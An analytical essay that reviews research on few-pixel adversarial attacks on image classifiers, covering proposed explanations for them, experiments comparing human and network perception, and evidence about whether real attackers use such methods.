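*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) measured how much it matters to keep pixel values within the valid range of 0 to 255. On ImageNet photographs, an attack that ignored this range fooled a VGG-16 network almost every time by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. Clipping the altered values to the valid range lowered the success rate to 13%, and clipping them at every step of the attack did not help.

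Their own attack keeps pixel values within the valid range. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the attack fooled the same type of network on every photograph but changed a median of 0.18% of the pixels, about five times as many as the unbounded attack. The comparison is rough because the unbounded figure is a mean, but it suggests that much of the extreme sparsity in the unbounded case depends on values that no image can contain.

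The range probably also explains why one of Shamir and colleagues' conclusions fits real images badly. They argue that adversarial training should not affect whether sparse adversarial examples exist, because it changes neither the number of labels nor the network's piecewise linear form. But with ten pixels changed (30 input values, well above the predicted 11), the sAT network, which was trained against sparse attacks, still labelled more than half of the test images correctly, while a standard network got almost all of them wrong. A better attack would lower the sAT network's accuracy, but to remove the difference it would have to succeed on a great many images where the current attack failed.

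The hyperplane argument is best read as a reason to expect few-pixel attacks in general, because even a simple classifier with many inputs and few outputs gives an attacker a huge number of small combinations of inputs to choose from. It does not predict how many pixels an attacker must change to fool a particular network.

### Linearity: many small effects that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the best-known explanation of attacks that change the whole image. In a linear model, a score changes by the sum of each input's change times its weight. If an image has thousands of inputs, tiny effects in the same direction can add up to a large one.

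Changing a few pixels usually shifts a linear classifier's score much less than changing every pixel slightly. Suppose all 3,072 weights of a linear CIFAR-10 classifier have a size of 0.01. Changing every input by 0.03 in the right direction can shift the score by 0.92. Turning one mid-grey pixel fully dark or bright in each channel shifts it by at most 3 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.015, so an attacker would need to change 62 such pixels to get the same effect. One-pixel attacks can therefore work on a linear model only if a few weights are unusually large or the image is already very close to a decision boundary.

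Su and colleagues changed only one pixel, so they doubt that explaining a classifier's sensitivity requires many small changes to add up. Their result shows that changes needn't add up across pixels. They could still add up inside the network, where one pixel can affect hundreds of units in the first layer and thousands a few layers later.

Later evidence on linearity is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption with attacks that shift every input by the same small amount. The original and attacked images lay in different linear regions, and the network had more bends along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, and counting the bends doesn't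 measure how sharp they are.

A linear approximation is less accurate for sparse changes. The boundary is flat only close to the image, so SparseFool's flat approximation often failed to reach it in one step, and Modas and colleagues had to repeat the approximation several times. The tests of gradient-guided attacks also support this, since the predicted effects of full pixel changes correlated poorly with the true effects.

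Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, offer some support for accumulation. They limited the total change to an image (its ℓ1 distance) and tested attacks with and without a cap on the change to each colour value. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a total limit of 20, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255 per value, which spreads the same total change over at least 1,275 values.

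They ran 18 such comparisons on networks with standard training. In each, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, and the median was 97%. This is roughly what we would expect if a network mostly adds up many similar effects, because changing a few values a lot would then work about as well as changing many values slightly.

One of their attacks lost much of its advantage on XCiT networks trained against ℓ∞ changes. It kept 95% of its success only when there was no cap. That makes sense, because those networks had learned to resist small changes everywhere, so small changes can't replace the effect of large changes to single values. None of these tests limited the number of changed pixels, so they don't show how few would have been enough.

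### Concentration: little room far from a boundary

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that if a set fills at least half of a high-dimensional cube, almost every point in the cube is close to it. All possible images form such a cube, with one dimension per input value. If a classifier labels no more than half of these images "cat", then most of them are close to an image that it labels as something else.

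Their theorem on sparse changes makes this exact. Take a random image from such a class. With a probability of at least

1 − 2U × exp(−ε² / n),

either the classifier already gets it wrong or someone can change its label by altering at most ε of its n values. The altered values stay within the valid range, which is an advantage over the hyperplane argument, though the theorem does not let the attacker choose the new label.

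U measures how tightly the class is packed. It is 1 if the images are spread evenly over the cube, like random noise. For such a class with 3,072 values per image, the theorem guarantees that at least 99% of images are misclassified or vulnerable to changes in 128 values. With 150,528 values, as in an ImageNet photograph, the number rises to 893. It grows with the square root of n, so it is a smaller share of a larger image.

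Photographs of cats are not spread evenly across all possible images, as random noise is. Suppose every value in a class stays within half of its possible range, with the images spread evenly inside that smaller cube. Then U is 2^3072, and the theorem gives the same guarantee only when 2,561 of the 3,072 values can change. If every value stays within a third of its range, the theorem does not give that guarantee at all. Real images are packed far more tightly than that, because most pixels closely resemble their neighbours.

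Shafahi and colleagues discuss this exception. They found CIFAR-10 classifiers much easier to fool than classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same number of inputs. They attribute the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images, which makes U smaller, and conclude that the number of inputs alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. Their experiment measured ℓ2 distance, so it supports the general idea more than the claim about sparse changes.

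Even with the most favourable value of U, the theorem gives no guarantee for a single changed value. It also applies to every classifier for the same images, so it can't explain why one network is much weaker than another. The standard network and sAT classify the same images, so the gap between them at ten pixels must come from the networks and their training.

### Non-robust features: patterns that people don't use

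Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely partly on non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the label on ordinary images but that a small change can erase or reverse. On this view, an attack succeeds by changing information that normally helps the network classify images correctly.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* summarizes the experiment that provides the main evidence. Researchers altered images so that a network mislabeled them, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. For example, a picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled "dog". The new network nevertheless classified unaltered images with useful accuracy. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so those made to the cat picture must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of dogs.

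If the same explanation applies to sparse attacks, the changed pixels should also carry information about the new label. This is plausible for 50 pixels, which can form spots or edges, but less so for one. A single magenta dot is not typical of dogs, though it might activate a unit that normally responds to a useful feature, such as a small bright point in an eye.

Modas and colleagues report that their sparse attack tended to change pixels with a shared meaning across different images and networks, which fits the idea. But they judged this by eye, and under almost any explanation, changes to the main object would matter more than changes to the background.

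Because ℓ∞-trained networks fail against sparse attacks, the thesis also concludes that sparse and ℓ∞ attacks exploit different features. That is possible, but the much larger size of sparse changes could also explain the failure.

Repeating the relabelling experiment with few-pixel attacks would be a more direct test. If a network trained only on the attacked images and their wrong labels could recognise dogs in unaltered photos, the changed pixels would have to carry real information about dogs. If it learned nothing useful, the attacks would look more like quirks of the network they fooled.

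More recent work connects non-robust features to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them all separate. For example, a network can represent three features as three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next. Raising one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5, even if nothing relevant to them has changed in the image.

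*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows, in toy models and vision transformers, that attacks can exploit this interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds a test on synthetic data, where the researchers chose in advance which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, so it had fewer to fit into the same space.

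The synthetic test supports the claim that non-robust features exist and that adversarial training removes them, at least where researchers built them in. Interference could also explain how one pixel can change the predicted class without resembling anything in the new class, since the pixel could trigger an unrelated feature that disturbs a feature of the new class. But the 2025 paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for such weaknesses, not necessary, and predicts that the mechanism will vary between attacks and models.

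## Whether the result shows that classifiers are unexpectedly brittle

Many readers of the one-pixel result draw a conclusion about what networks learn, as well as how often they fail. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Changing a few pixels doesn't change what a picture shows.
2. A person who sees the altered picture still names its subject correctly.
3. The classifier, which was right before, now gives a wrong label.
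4. So the classifier relies on something other than what people use, and its good test results hide this.

The attack results establish step 3 for standard networks and small images. The other steps are less certain, and much of the argument's force comes from an assumption missing from the list, that the change is tiny.

### How small a one-pixel change is

One pixel is only 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of an ImageNet image, but these percentages don't measure how much the pixel's colour changes. Changing a pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 distance of √3, or about 1.73, the largest possible for a one-pixel change.

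Robustness tests based on ℓ2 distance usually allow a distance of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. The attacks by Su and colleagues changed colour channels by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 158 on ImageNet. For a given average, the ℓ2 distance is smallest when all three channels change equally, so a minimum distance can be calculated from these figures.

| Change | ℓ2 distance | Multiple of the usual limit |
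|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, average one-pixel attack | at least 0.84 to 0.98 | at least 1.7 to 2.0 |
| ImageNet, one pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, average one-pixel attack | at least 1.07 | at least 0.36 |
| ImageNet, 50 pixels from black to white | 12.2 | 4.1 |

The average one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 changes the image by more than the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Under that limit, an attacker who changes all three channels of one pixel equally can move each by at most 73 of the 255 steps in its range.

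Low resolution makes the phrase "one pixel" even more misleading. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 by 224 by repeating its pixels turns each original pixel into a 7-by-7 block, so by area, a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 is like changing a 49-pixel block of a photograph that size. Morshed and colleagues, who otherwise argue strongly that classifiers are fragile, accept that the weakness is more pronounced in low-resolution images and shallow networks, where each pixel carries more of the meaning.

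Changes smaller than the one-pixel attack's can also fool classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) report that an attack limited by ℓ∞ distance achieved similar results with 12% of the one-pixel attack's perturbation. Vargas co-invented the one-pixel attack, so this comparison does not come from a rival.

None of these distances measures how large a change looks to a person. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a test in which people identified the point at which each of several kinds of change became just noticeable. The number of pixels changed at that point differed vastly from one kind to another, but it would have been the same if people judged size by counting pixels.

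*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites experiments with people as evidence that ℓ0 distance approximates human perception well. Its summary of those experiments supports only the narrower claim that people tolerate changes to a few pixels. That claim is enough for the argument, because the changed pixel doesn't have to be invisible.

### Whether the picture keeps its meaning

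Most attack papers assume step 1 without testing it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They count a label as wrong if it differs from the one people gave the original picture, and they note that the true class of an altered picture that no longer shows a real scene is hard to define.

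It is safe to assume that changing one pixel in a photograph leaves its correct label unchanged. The assumption becomes less safe as the attack is allowed to change a larger share of the pixels. In a handwritten digit, for example, a few dark pixels can close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9.

Two studies exploited this by looking for changes to an image that would alter the label people give it but not the network's label. For *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers generated 100 altered MNIST digits under an ℓ0 limit and 100 under an ℓ∞ limit, made others by hand, and showed them to 40 people. On the digits that people now labeled differently, networks trained to resist attacks tended to agree with people less often than other networks did. The earlier study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial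 Robustness* (2019), reports 38% agreement for one attack-resistant network and 54% for a baseline.

Changing enough pixels in a small enough image can change the correct answer. A network that never changes its answer when up to a set number of pixels are altered therefore doesn't necessarily see images as people do.

Papernot and colleagues found that volunteers still named most of the altered digits correctly. This is compatible with the later studies, because Papernot and colleagues' attack chose pixels to mislead a network, while the later researchers chose them to mislead people. The volunteers' answers support step 2 for ordinary sparse attacks on digits. Su and colleagues did not run a similar test on their one-pixel images, presumably because it seemed obvious that people would still recognize them. That is probably true of most of the images, though some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard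 to make out even unaltered.

### Random noise and the worst pixel

An attack searches for the most damaging change within its limit, while a camera fault or a speck of dust alters pixels without regard to their effect on the classifier. A classifier that is easily fooled by attacks can therefore still rarely fail because of accidental changes.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two. They add Gaussian noise, meaning a random amount drawn from a bell curve, to every value in a picture and record how often the classifier makes a mistake. For a linear classifier, this error rate fixes the ℓ2 distance from the original picture to the nearest mistake:

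d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the fraction of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest mistake is therefore 0.23 away.

A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies about 5.54 (0.1 × √3,072) from the original, 24 times as far as the nearest misclassified picture, which is at 0.23. The gap is this large because the noise spreads over 3,072 directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Along that direction, the noise typically moves the picture by about 0.1 and goes past 0.23 only 1% of the time, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into that direction.

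Networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that for most test images, on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the distance to the nearest mistake was close to the linear prediction. Adversarially trained networks differed from the prediction the most, and their mistakes were farther away than predicted. For one panda photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" mistake would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found a mistake at 0.024, so the nearest mistake can be much closer than the distance predicted for one particular label.

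They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as anyone should expect, given the networks' errors under noise. This is a good argument that the brittleness is not unexpected, but it doesn't show that the classifiers aren't brittle. A network that misclassifies 1% of noisy pictures that people can still recognize has a defect, whether or not an attacker is involved.

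Their experiments limit ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance and don't test sparse changes, but the linear model gives a rough estimate for such changes. If the classifier's 3,072 weights all have the same size, changing every channel of a mid-grey pixel by 0.5 in the harmful direction moves the picture 1.5/√3,072, or 0.027, towards the boundary. Nine such pixels would cover the distance of 0.23. That is the same order of magnitude as the result for the standard CIFAR-10 network in the earlier comparison, which kept 21.8% accuracy with three pixels changed and almost none with ten. However, the 1% error rate is only an assumption about that network.

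Errors under noise are good evidence that an attack exists nearby, but a successful attack shows little about how often ordinary disturbances will cause mistakes. If the boundary stays at 0.23 and the noise is halved to σ = 0.05, the linear classifier gets fewer than two noisy copies in a million wrong, yet an attacker can reach the boundary as easily as before.

The same gap appears with single pixels. Vargas and Su fooled a ResNet on 33% of CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel, but when they moved the same colour to a random position in those images, the label changed only 3.1% of the time. If the labels of the remaining images never change, a randomly placed bad pixel would change about 1% of all labels. A dead pixel, stuck at black, would probably change fewer, because the attack chose each colour to fool the classifier on that image. This estimate suggests that the worst pixel is about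 thirty times as likely to cause an error as a random one, though it can't replace a test with real dead pixels.

Impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to extremes, is the closest ordinary counterpart to a larger sparse attack, though it usually changes far more values than a few-pixel attack does. Ford and colleagues found that an Inception v3 network correctly labelled 38.0% of ImageNet photographs with impulse noise, averaged over five levels of severity, whereas networks of this design correctly label about 78% of clean photographs. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under impulse noise to 66.4%.

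The gain from training with noise was itself fragile. On a public version of the same test, which stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files, accuracy rose only from 34.7% to 37.7%. Nobody had attacked these pictures, and the difference between the compressed and uncompressed versions was hard for a person to see.

These results come from a mid-2010s network design, and networks have since become more robust to ordinary distortions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which networks trained on more data outperformed people on some kinds of noise, though the networks' mistakes still differed systematically from human ones.

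### Experiments with people

Step 4 would fail if people made the same mistakes as networks. Several experiments have tested whether they do, mostly using faint changes to the whole image.

Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to each of ten networks that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They then designed changes to the pictures to fool all ten networks at once. Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

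People made more mistakes on these pictures than on control pictures with the same change added upside down, so poorer image quality alone can't easily explain the mistakes. When a picture showed neither of the two options, people were also more likely to choose the label the attack targeted. But with unlimited time, they generally still named the altered pictures correctly.

Veerabadran and colleagues report that the attack raised the error rate by four to nine percentage points in their first experiment. That experiment appears to reuse the earlier paper's data rather than replicate its result, because both papers report 38 participants, with 35, 32 and 24 in the three comparisons. Their later experiments are new and remove the time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose, for example, the more cat-like version.

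Even when no pixel value had changed by more than two steps out of 255, people's choices followed the attack slightly more often than chance. In the experiment that compared attacks towards two different wrong labels, they followed it on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to create the changes followed it on 85.3%. People also made few errors when they only had to name a picture, even at the largest change of 16 steps.

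These faint attacks therefore affect both people and networks, but networks far more. When people have to choose between near-identical pictures, the attacks shift their choices by two percentage points, whereas they change a network's answer outright.

Two experiments used sparse or localized changes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people 100 images of digits in which an attack had altered up to 14% of the pixels. The participants knew the true digit and had to guess which of the other nine a network had reported. Zhou and Firestone write that 89% of participants did better than chance, which seems to show strong agreement between people and networks.

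Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant matched the network on 16% of the digits, only slightly above the 11% expected from guessing. The 89% figure is the share of participants who beat chance, however narrowly. In another experiment, with 48 labels to choose from, the same method would count 45% of participants as agreeing with the network even if they were all blindfolded.

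The other experiment used LaVAN, an attack that changes about 2% of a photograph's pixels in one corner. The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people preferred the network's wrong label to a random one for all 22 pictures. Average agreement with the network was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect is real, but the altered corner sometimes looks like a small version of the wrong object. If a network labels a photograph "milk can" because there is a tiny milk can in the corner, it is giving too much weight to something people can also see.

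These two experiments tested whether people can work out a network's mistake, not whether they make the same mistake themselves. The changes also covered much more than one pixel in a thousand. For isolated pixels in photographs, step 2 still rests mainly on common sense.

Sparse changes have one advantage over faint ones for comparing people with networks. Zhou and Firestone point out that people may be unaffected by faint changes only because their eyes can't resolve them, which would tell us little about how they recognize objects. People can see a bright dot in an enlarged picture, so the limits of their eyesight can't explain why the dot changes the network's answer but not theirs.

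### Different information, or a different use of it

Step 4 is the claim that the classifier relies on something other than what people use. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the classifier fails, because two systems can use the same information and differ only in how they combine it.

If eight of the nine thermometers in a room show 20 degrees and a faulty one shows 200, the median reading is still 20 degrees, but the mean is 40. A network that adds up evidence without discarding implausible values could likewise recognize ears and whiskers much as people do, and still fail because of one extreme pixel.

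Non-robust features, the predictive patterns that people don't use, are another possible explanation. A one-pixel attack alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since either would produce the same wrong label.

Experiments that ask people to choose a label can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with synthetic patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. When the wrong options were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong options had similar visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, these options included a lighter and a table lamp. People could narrow the pattern down to a group of objects with similar colours or shapes but couldn't pick out the network's choice.

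Their finding supports the view that networks and people classify images differently. But the pictures weren't sparse adversarial examples, so the finding can't show that changing a few pixels reveals the same difference.

### What sparse tests add

Kotyan and Vargas tested seven network designs and several defences under both a pixel budget and the more common ℓ∞ limit. They report that measured robustness can vary significantly between the two, and recommend always using both.

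Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes do badly when an attacker can change 20 pixels, and someone who tested them only with faint changes would have missed this.

A second test adds less when it allows similar changes to the first. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of networks that predict brain activity, used both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and found a correlation of 0.97 between the results. This agreement is unsurprising because both limits let an attacker spread small changes over the whole picture. A pixel budget differs more from either limit, since it lets an attacker change a few pixels by a large amount.

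Testing on corrupted images can also reveal weaknesses that few-pixel and ℓ∞ tests would miss. In tests by Ford and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was only 55% accurate on pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with about 85% for an ordinary network.

### Reasons to study the attack without an attacker

Su and colleagues present the one-pixel attack partly as a way to explore the space around an ordinary image. If every possible image is a point in that space, changing one greyscale pixel moves the point along a line. Changing a colour pixel moves it within a three-dimensional slice, with one dimension per channel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 such slices, and the attack tests how many of them contain an image that the classifier labels differently. Unlike attacks that make small changes to every pixel, it can make large changes, but only in a few dimensions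 at a time.

Limiting the attack to one pixel also makes nearly exhaustive testing possible. Trying each of the eight extreme colours at every position of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 runs of the network, fewer than the average search by Su and colleagues. The result doesn't depend on how good the search method is.

Psychologists and neuroscientists use altered images to test image networks that some of them propose as models of human vision. A good model should reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes adversarial images as a tool for testing where networks and the brain differ. A bright pixel that changes a network's answer but not a person's counts against the network as a model of human vision, whether or not anyone would ever attack a deployed system.

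Engineers can also check a claimed defence without running an attack, by measuring accuracy on randomly corrupted images. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check is fallible, because they also found an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small attacks but handled noise no better than before.

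### The strongest claim the evidence allows

A classifier with standard training can label a small picture correctly and then mislabel it when a few pixels are changed, even though the changes are visible and would give a person no reason to change the answer. Its accuracy on clean pictures doesn't reveal this weakness. It is fair to call such a classifier brittle, and on CIFAR-10 this applies to nearly every image if the attack can change ten pixels. The brittleness is unexpected only if the expectation was based on clean test scores, since errors under random noise already indicated that misclassified images lie close to correctly classified ones. A few-pixel attack can't establish the further claim that the network has learned nothing about what a cat looks like.

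## Whether real attackers would work this way

A classifier can be brittle without anyone having a reason to exploit it. Someone who attacks a deployed system wants a result, such as a delivered advertisement or an approved payment, and will change a few pixels only if nothing easier works. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) based their critique of the field on this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They identified well over fifty papers on defences that all assume the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a fixed distance.

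One of the critics, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which helped establish that contest. According to the critique, the contest's inventors meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that good solutions would also work against realistic attacks. By 2018, the best solutions did not seem to work against them.

### Five kinds of attacker freedom

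Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker may submit:

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given image, altered so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given image, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
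| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Passing a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes an unsuccessful search for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody notices. Such a change is often useful, because the attack lasts longer and is easier to deny. But an attacker who can't manage it can still make a more visible change or start from a different image.

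Few-pixel attacks fit this scheme badly. The changed pixels are often visible, at least in small images, so the attacks usually fail the first condition. They meet the second by preserving the content, but an attacker who only has to do that has no reason to stop at 20 pixels. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for example, crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. These methods alter nearly every pixel, but viewers tolerate this because they want to see the match.

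Gilmer and colleagues accept a limit on ℓ0 distance, the number of changes, in an earlier study of spam detection because they consider the study's justification realistic. One possible justification is that each word a spammer misspells makes the advertisement a little harder to read. In two papers on malware, the defender extracts a list of features from each program, and the attacker may change only a limited number of them. Gilmer and colleagues find this limit implausible because malware authors already encrypt and rewrite their programs wholesale and don't care how many features change.

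### The knocked-over stop sign

In the best-known stop sign attack, stickers make a classifier misread the sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the stickers are conspicuous and count as a small change only by ℓ0 distance. Making them also takes skill, and they may not work on the system in the car. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can instead put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues include a photograph of a sign lying on the ground and note that this attack works every time, in any light and from any angle.

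The comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because a missing sign endangers every driver and someone will probably report it. An attacker who wants only driverless cars to fail, or wants to hide the cause, would gain from a sign that people still read correctly. The critique's other point about signs is harder to answer. Cars have to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker, because signs blow over in the wind and some junctions never had the sign they should have.

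Other familiar examples have similar problems. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would defeat both the camera and the reviewer. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looks at the image will reverse the payment sooner than they would for an ordinary forgery.

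### Attacks that need no search

In the simplest attack in the critique, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier that makes errors on clean images is vulnerable to this, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy, as sTRADES does, makes the attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also drew a straight line at a random angle across handwritten digits and tested the images on a network that had withstood many attempts to break it with ℓ∞ changes. The method used no gradients or knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before the first mistake was six.

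Goodfellow disagrees with part of this in a passage under his own name. He thinks security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models.

His objection matters most when the attacker can't choose the image. If a website's filter misses 6% of banned pictures, a troll who wants to post any banned picture will succeed after about 17 attempts on average, without altering anything. Someone who wants to post one particular picture, to harass the person in it, gains nothing from the filter's mistakes on other pictures, and has to alter that one if the filter catches it. Searching for a few pixels to change might help him fool the filter, but crudely cropping the picture or drawing a line on it might work too.

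### What attackers have done

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues coined the slogan for the case against elaborate attacks, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify anyone who had used gradients to attack a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on this finding, but applies it only to break-ins on computer networks. Because of its age, the finding is weak evidence about attackers in 2026.

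The slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients" is a weaker objection to few-pixel attacks than to most other attacks, because differential evolution and Sparse-RS don't compute gradients either. If the target answered enough queries, a real attacker could use either method without contradicting Apruzzese and colleagues' findings.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Three were academic demonstrations, including a printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition. In two others, outside researchers found ways past a malware scanner and a spam filter and told the companies. Another was a leak of data and code from a face-recognition service, which could have helped an attacker.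 In the seventh, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, and neither side needed machine learning.

Only the eighth case involved criminals who fooled a model for money. They stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes (realistic synthetic video) to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office. They then obtained $77 million with false invoices. Their method was closer to a disguise than to a few-pixel change, because they made the whole picture.

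None of the eight cases depended on altering a few pixels, but eight cases are too few to show how rare such attacks are. Raff and his co-authors also left out incidents that relied on human effort alone, so their review can't measure how much more common crude attacks are.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined a company's deployed systems from the inside, with full access to systems that had millions of users. They concluded that unsophisticated attacks are more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

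In many of those systems, attackers could not set pixel values. In cloud services they could, but they could also replace the whole image. Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that attackers seldom succeed at the first attempt, even when they know everything about the system. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several bad inputs. That would hamper a pixel search, which uses the results of failed attempts to choose later ones.

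### How many queries outsiders get

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can do with their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gives outsiders the access a white-box attack needs. For black-box attacks, the figure was 34.6%.

The number of queries varied widely:

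| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

The original one-pixel search needed 12,400 to 20,000 queries per image on average. At most 24% of the participants described a system that would allow that many. Sparse-RS needed a median of only 25 queries when it could change 150 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, so it might succeed against up to 44% of the systems. But both searches need the model's scores, and the survey did not establish how many systems reveal scores as well as the final label.

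The survey covers AI of all kinds. More than half of the participants said each input to their model has at most about 1,000 values, a third as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Many of these systems probably don't classify photographs, so the percentages are only a rough guide to image classifiers. Most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America. They described their own systems and may not have known every way an attacker could gain access.

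### Why the record may be thin

A successful evasion can look exactly like an ordinary mistake. If a filter already misses 6% of banned pictures, nobody has much reason to inspect one more miss for altered pixels. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks would be, but the answers centred on the middle of the scale, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

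Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which would let auditors measure how common attacks are instead of relying on a lack of reports. If auditors inspect 300 random inputs and find no attack, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs are attacks, provided they can recognise one. Isolated bright dots would be easy to spot in an enlarged thumbnail but harder to spot in a large photograph.

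Another reason may be that attackers have little to gain. For example, criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays, and misleading a diagnostic model would earn them little. Raff and his co-authors expect this to change, because as a company fixes its ordinary security problems and improves its models, attacks on the models eventually become the easiest way in.

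### When a robust model is worth having

A company deciding whether to train a more robust model needs to know how often attackers will appear. Raff and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more mistakes under attack than without one. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

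p × A = z.

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 networks lose more than that. sTRADES is about 4.2 points less accurate than a standard network at 94%, which puts the break-even point at 4.5%. Even this is too kind to sTRADES, because it labels at most 46.7% of images correctly when the attacker can change 20 pixels. The standard network gets almost none right. With these figures, the break-even condition becomes

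p × 46.7 = (1 − p) × 4.2,

so attacks must make up about 8% of inputs. If a mistake under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the figure falls to 0.9%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for faint changes to the whole image, in which one defended model became worthwhile once attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

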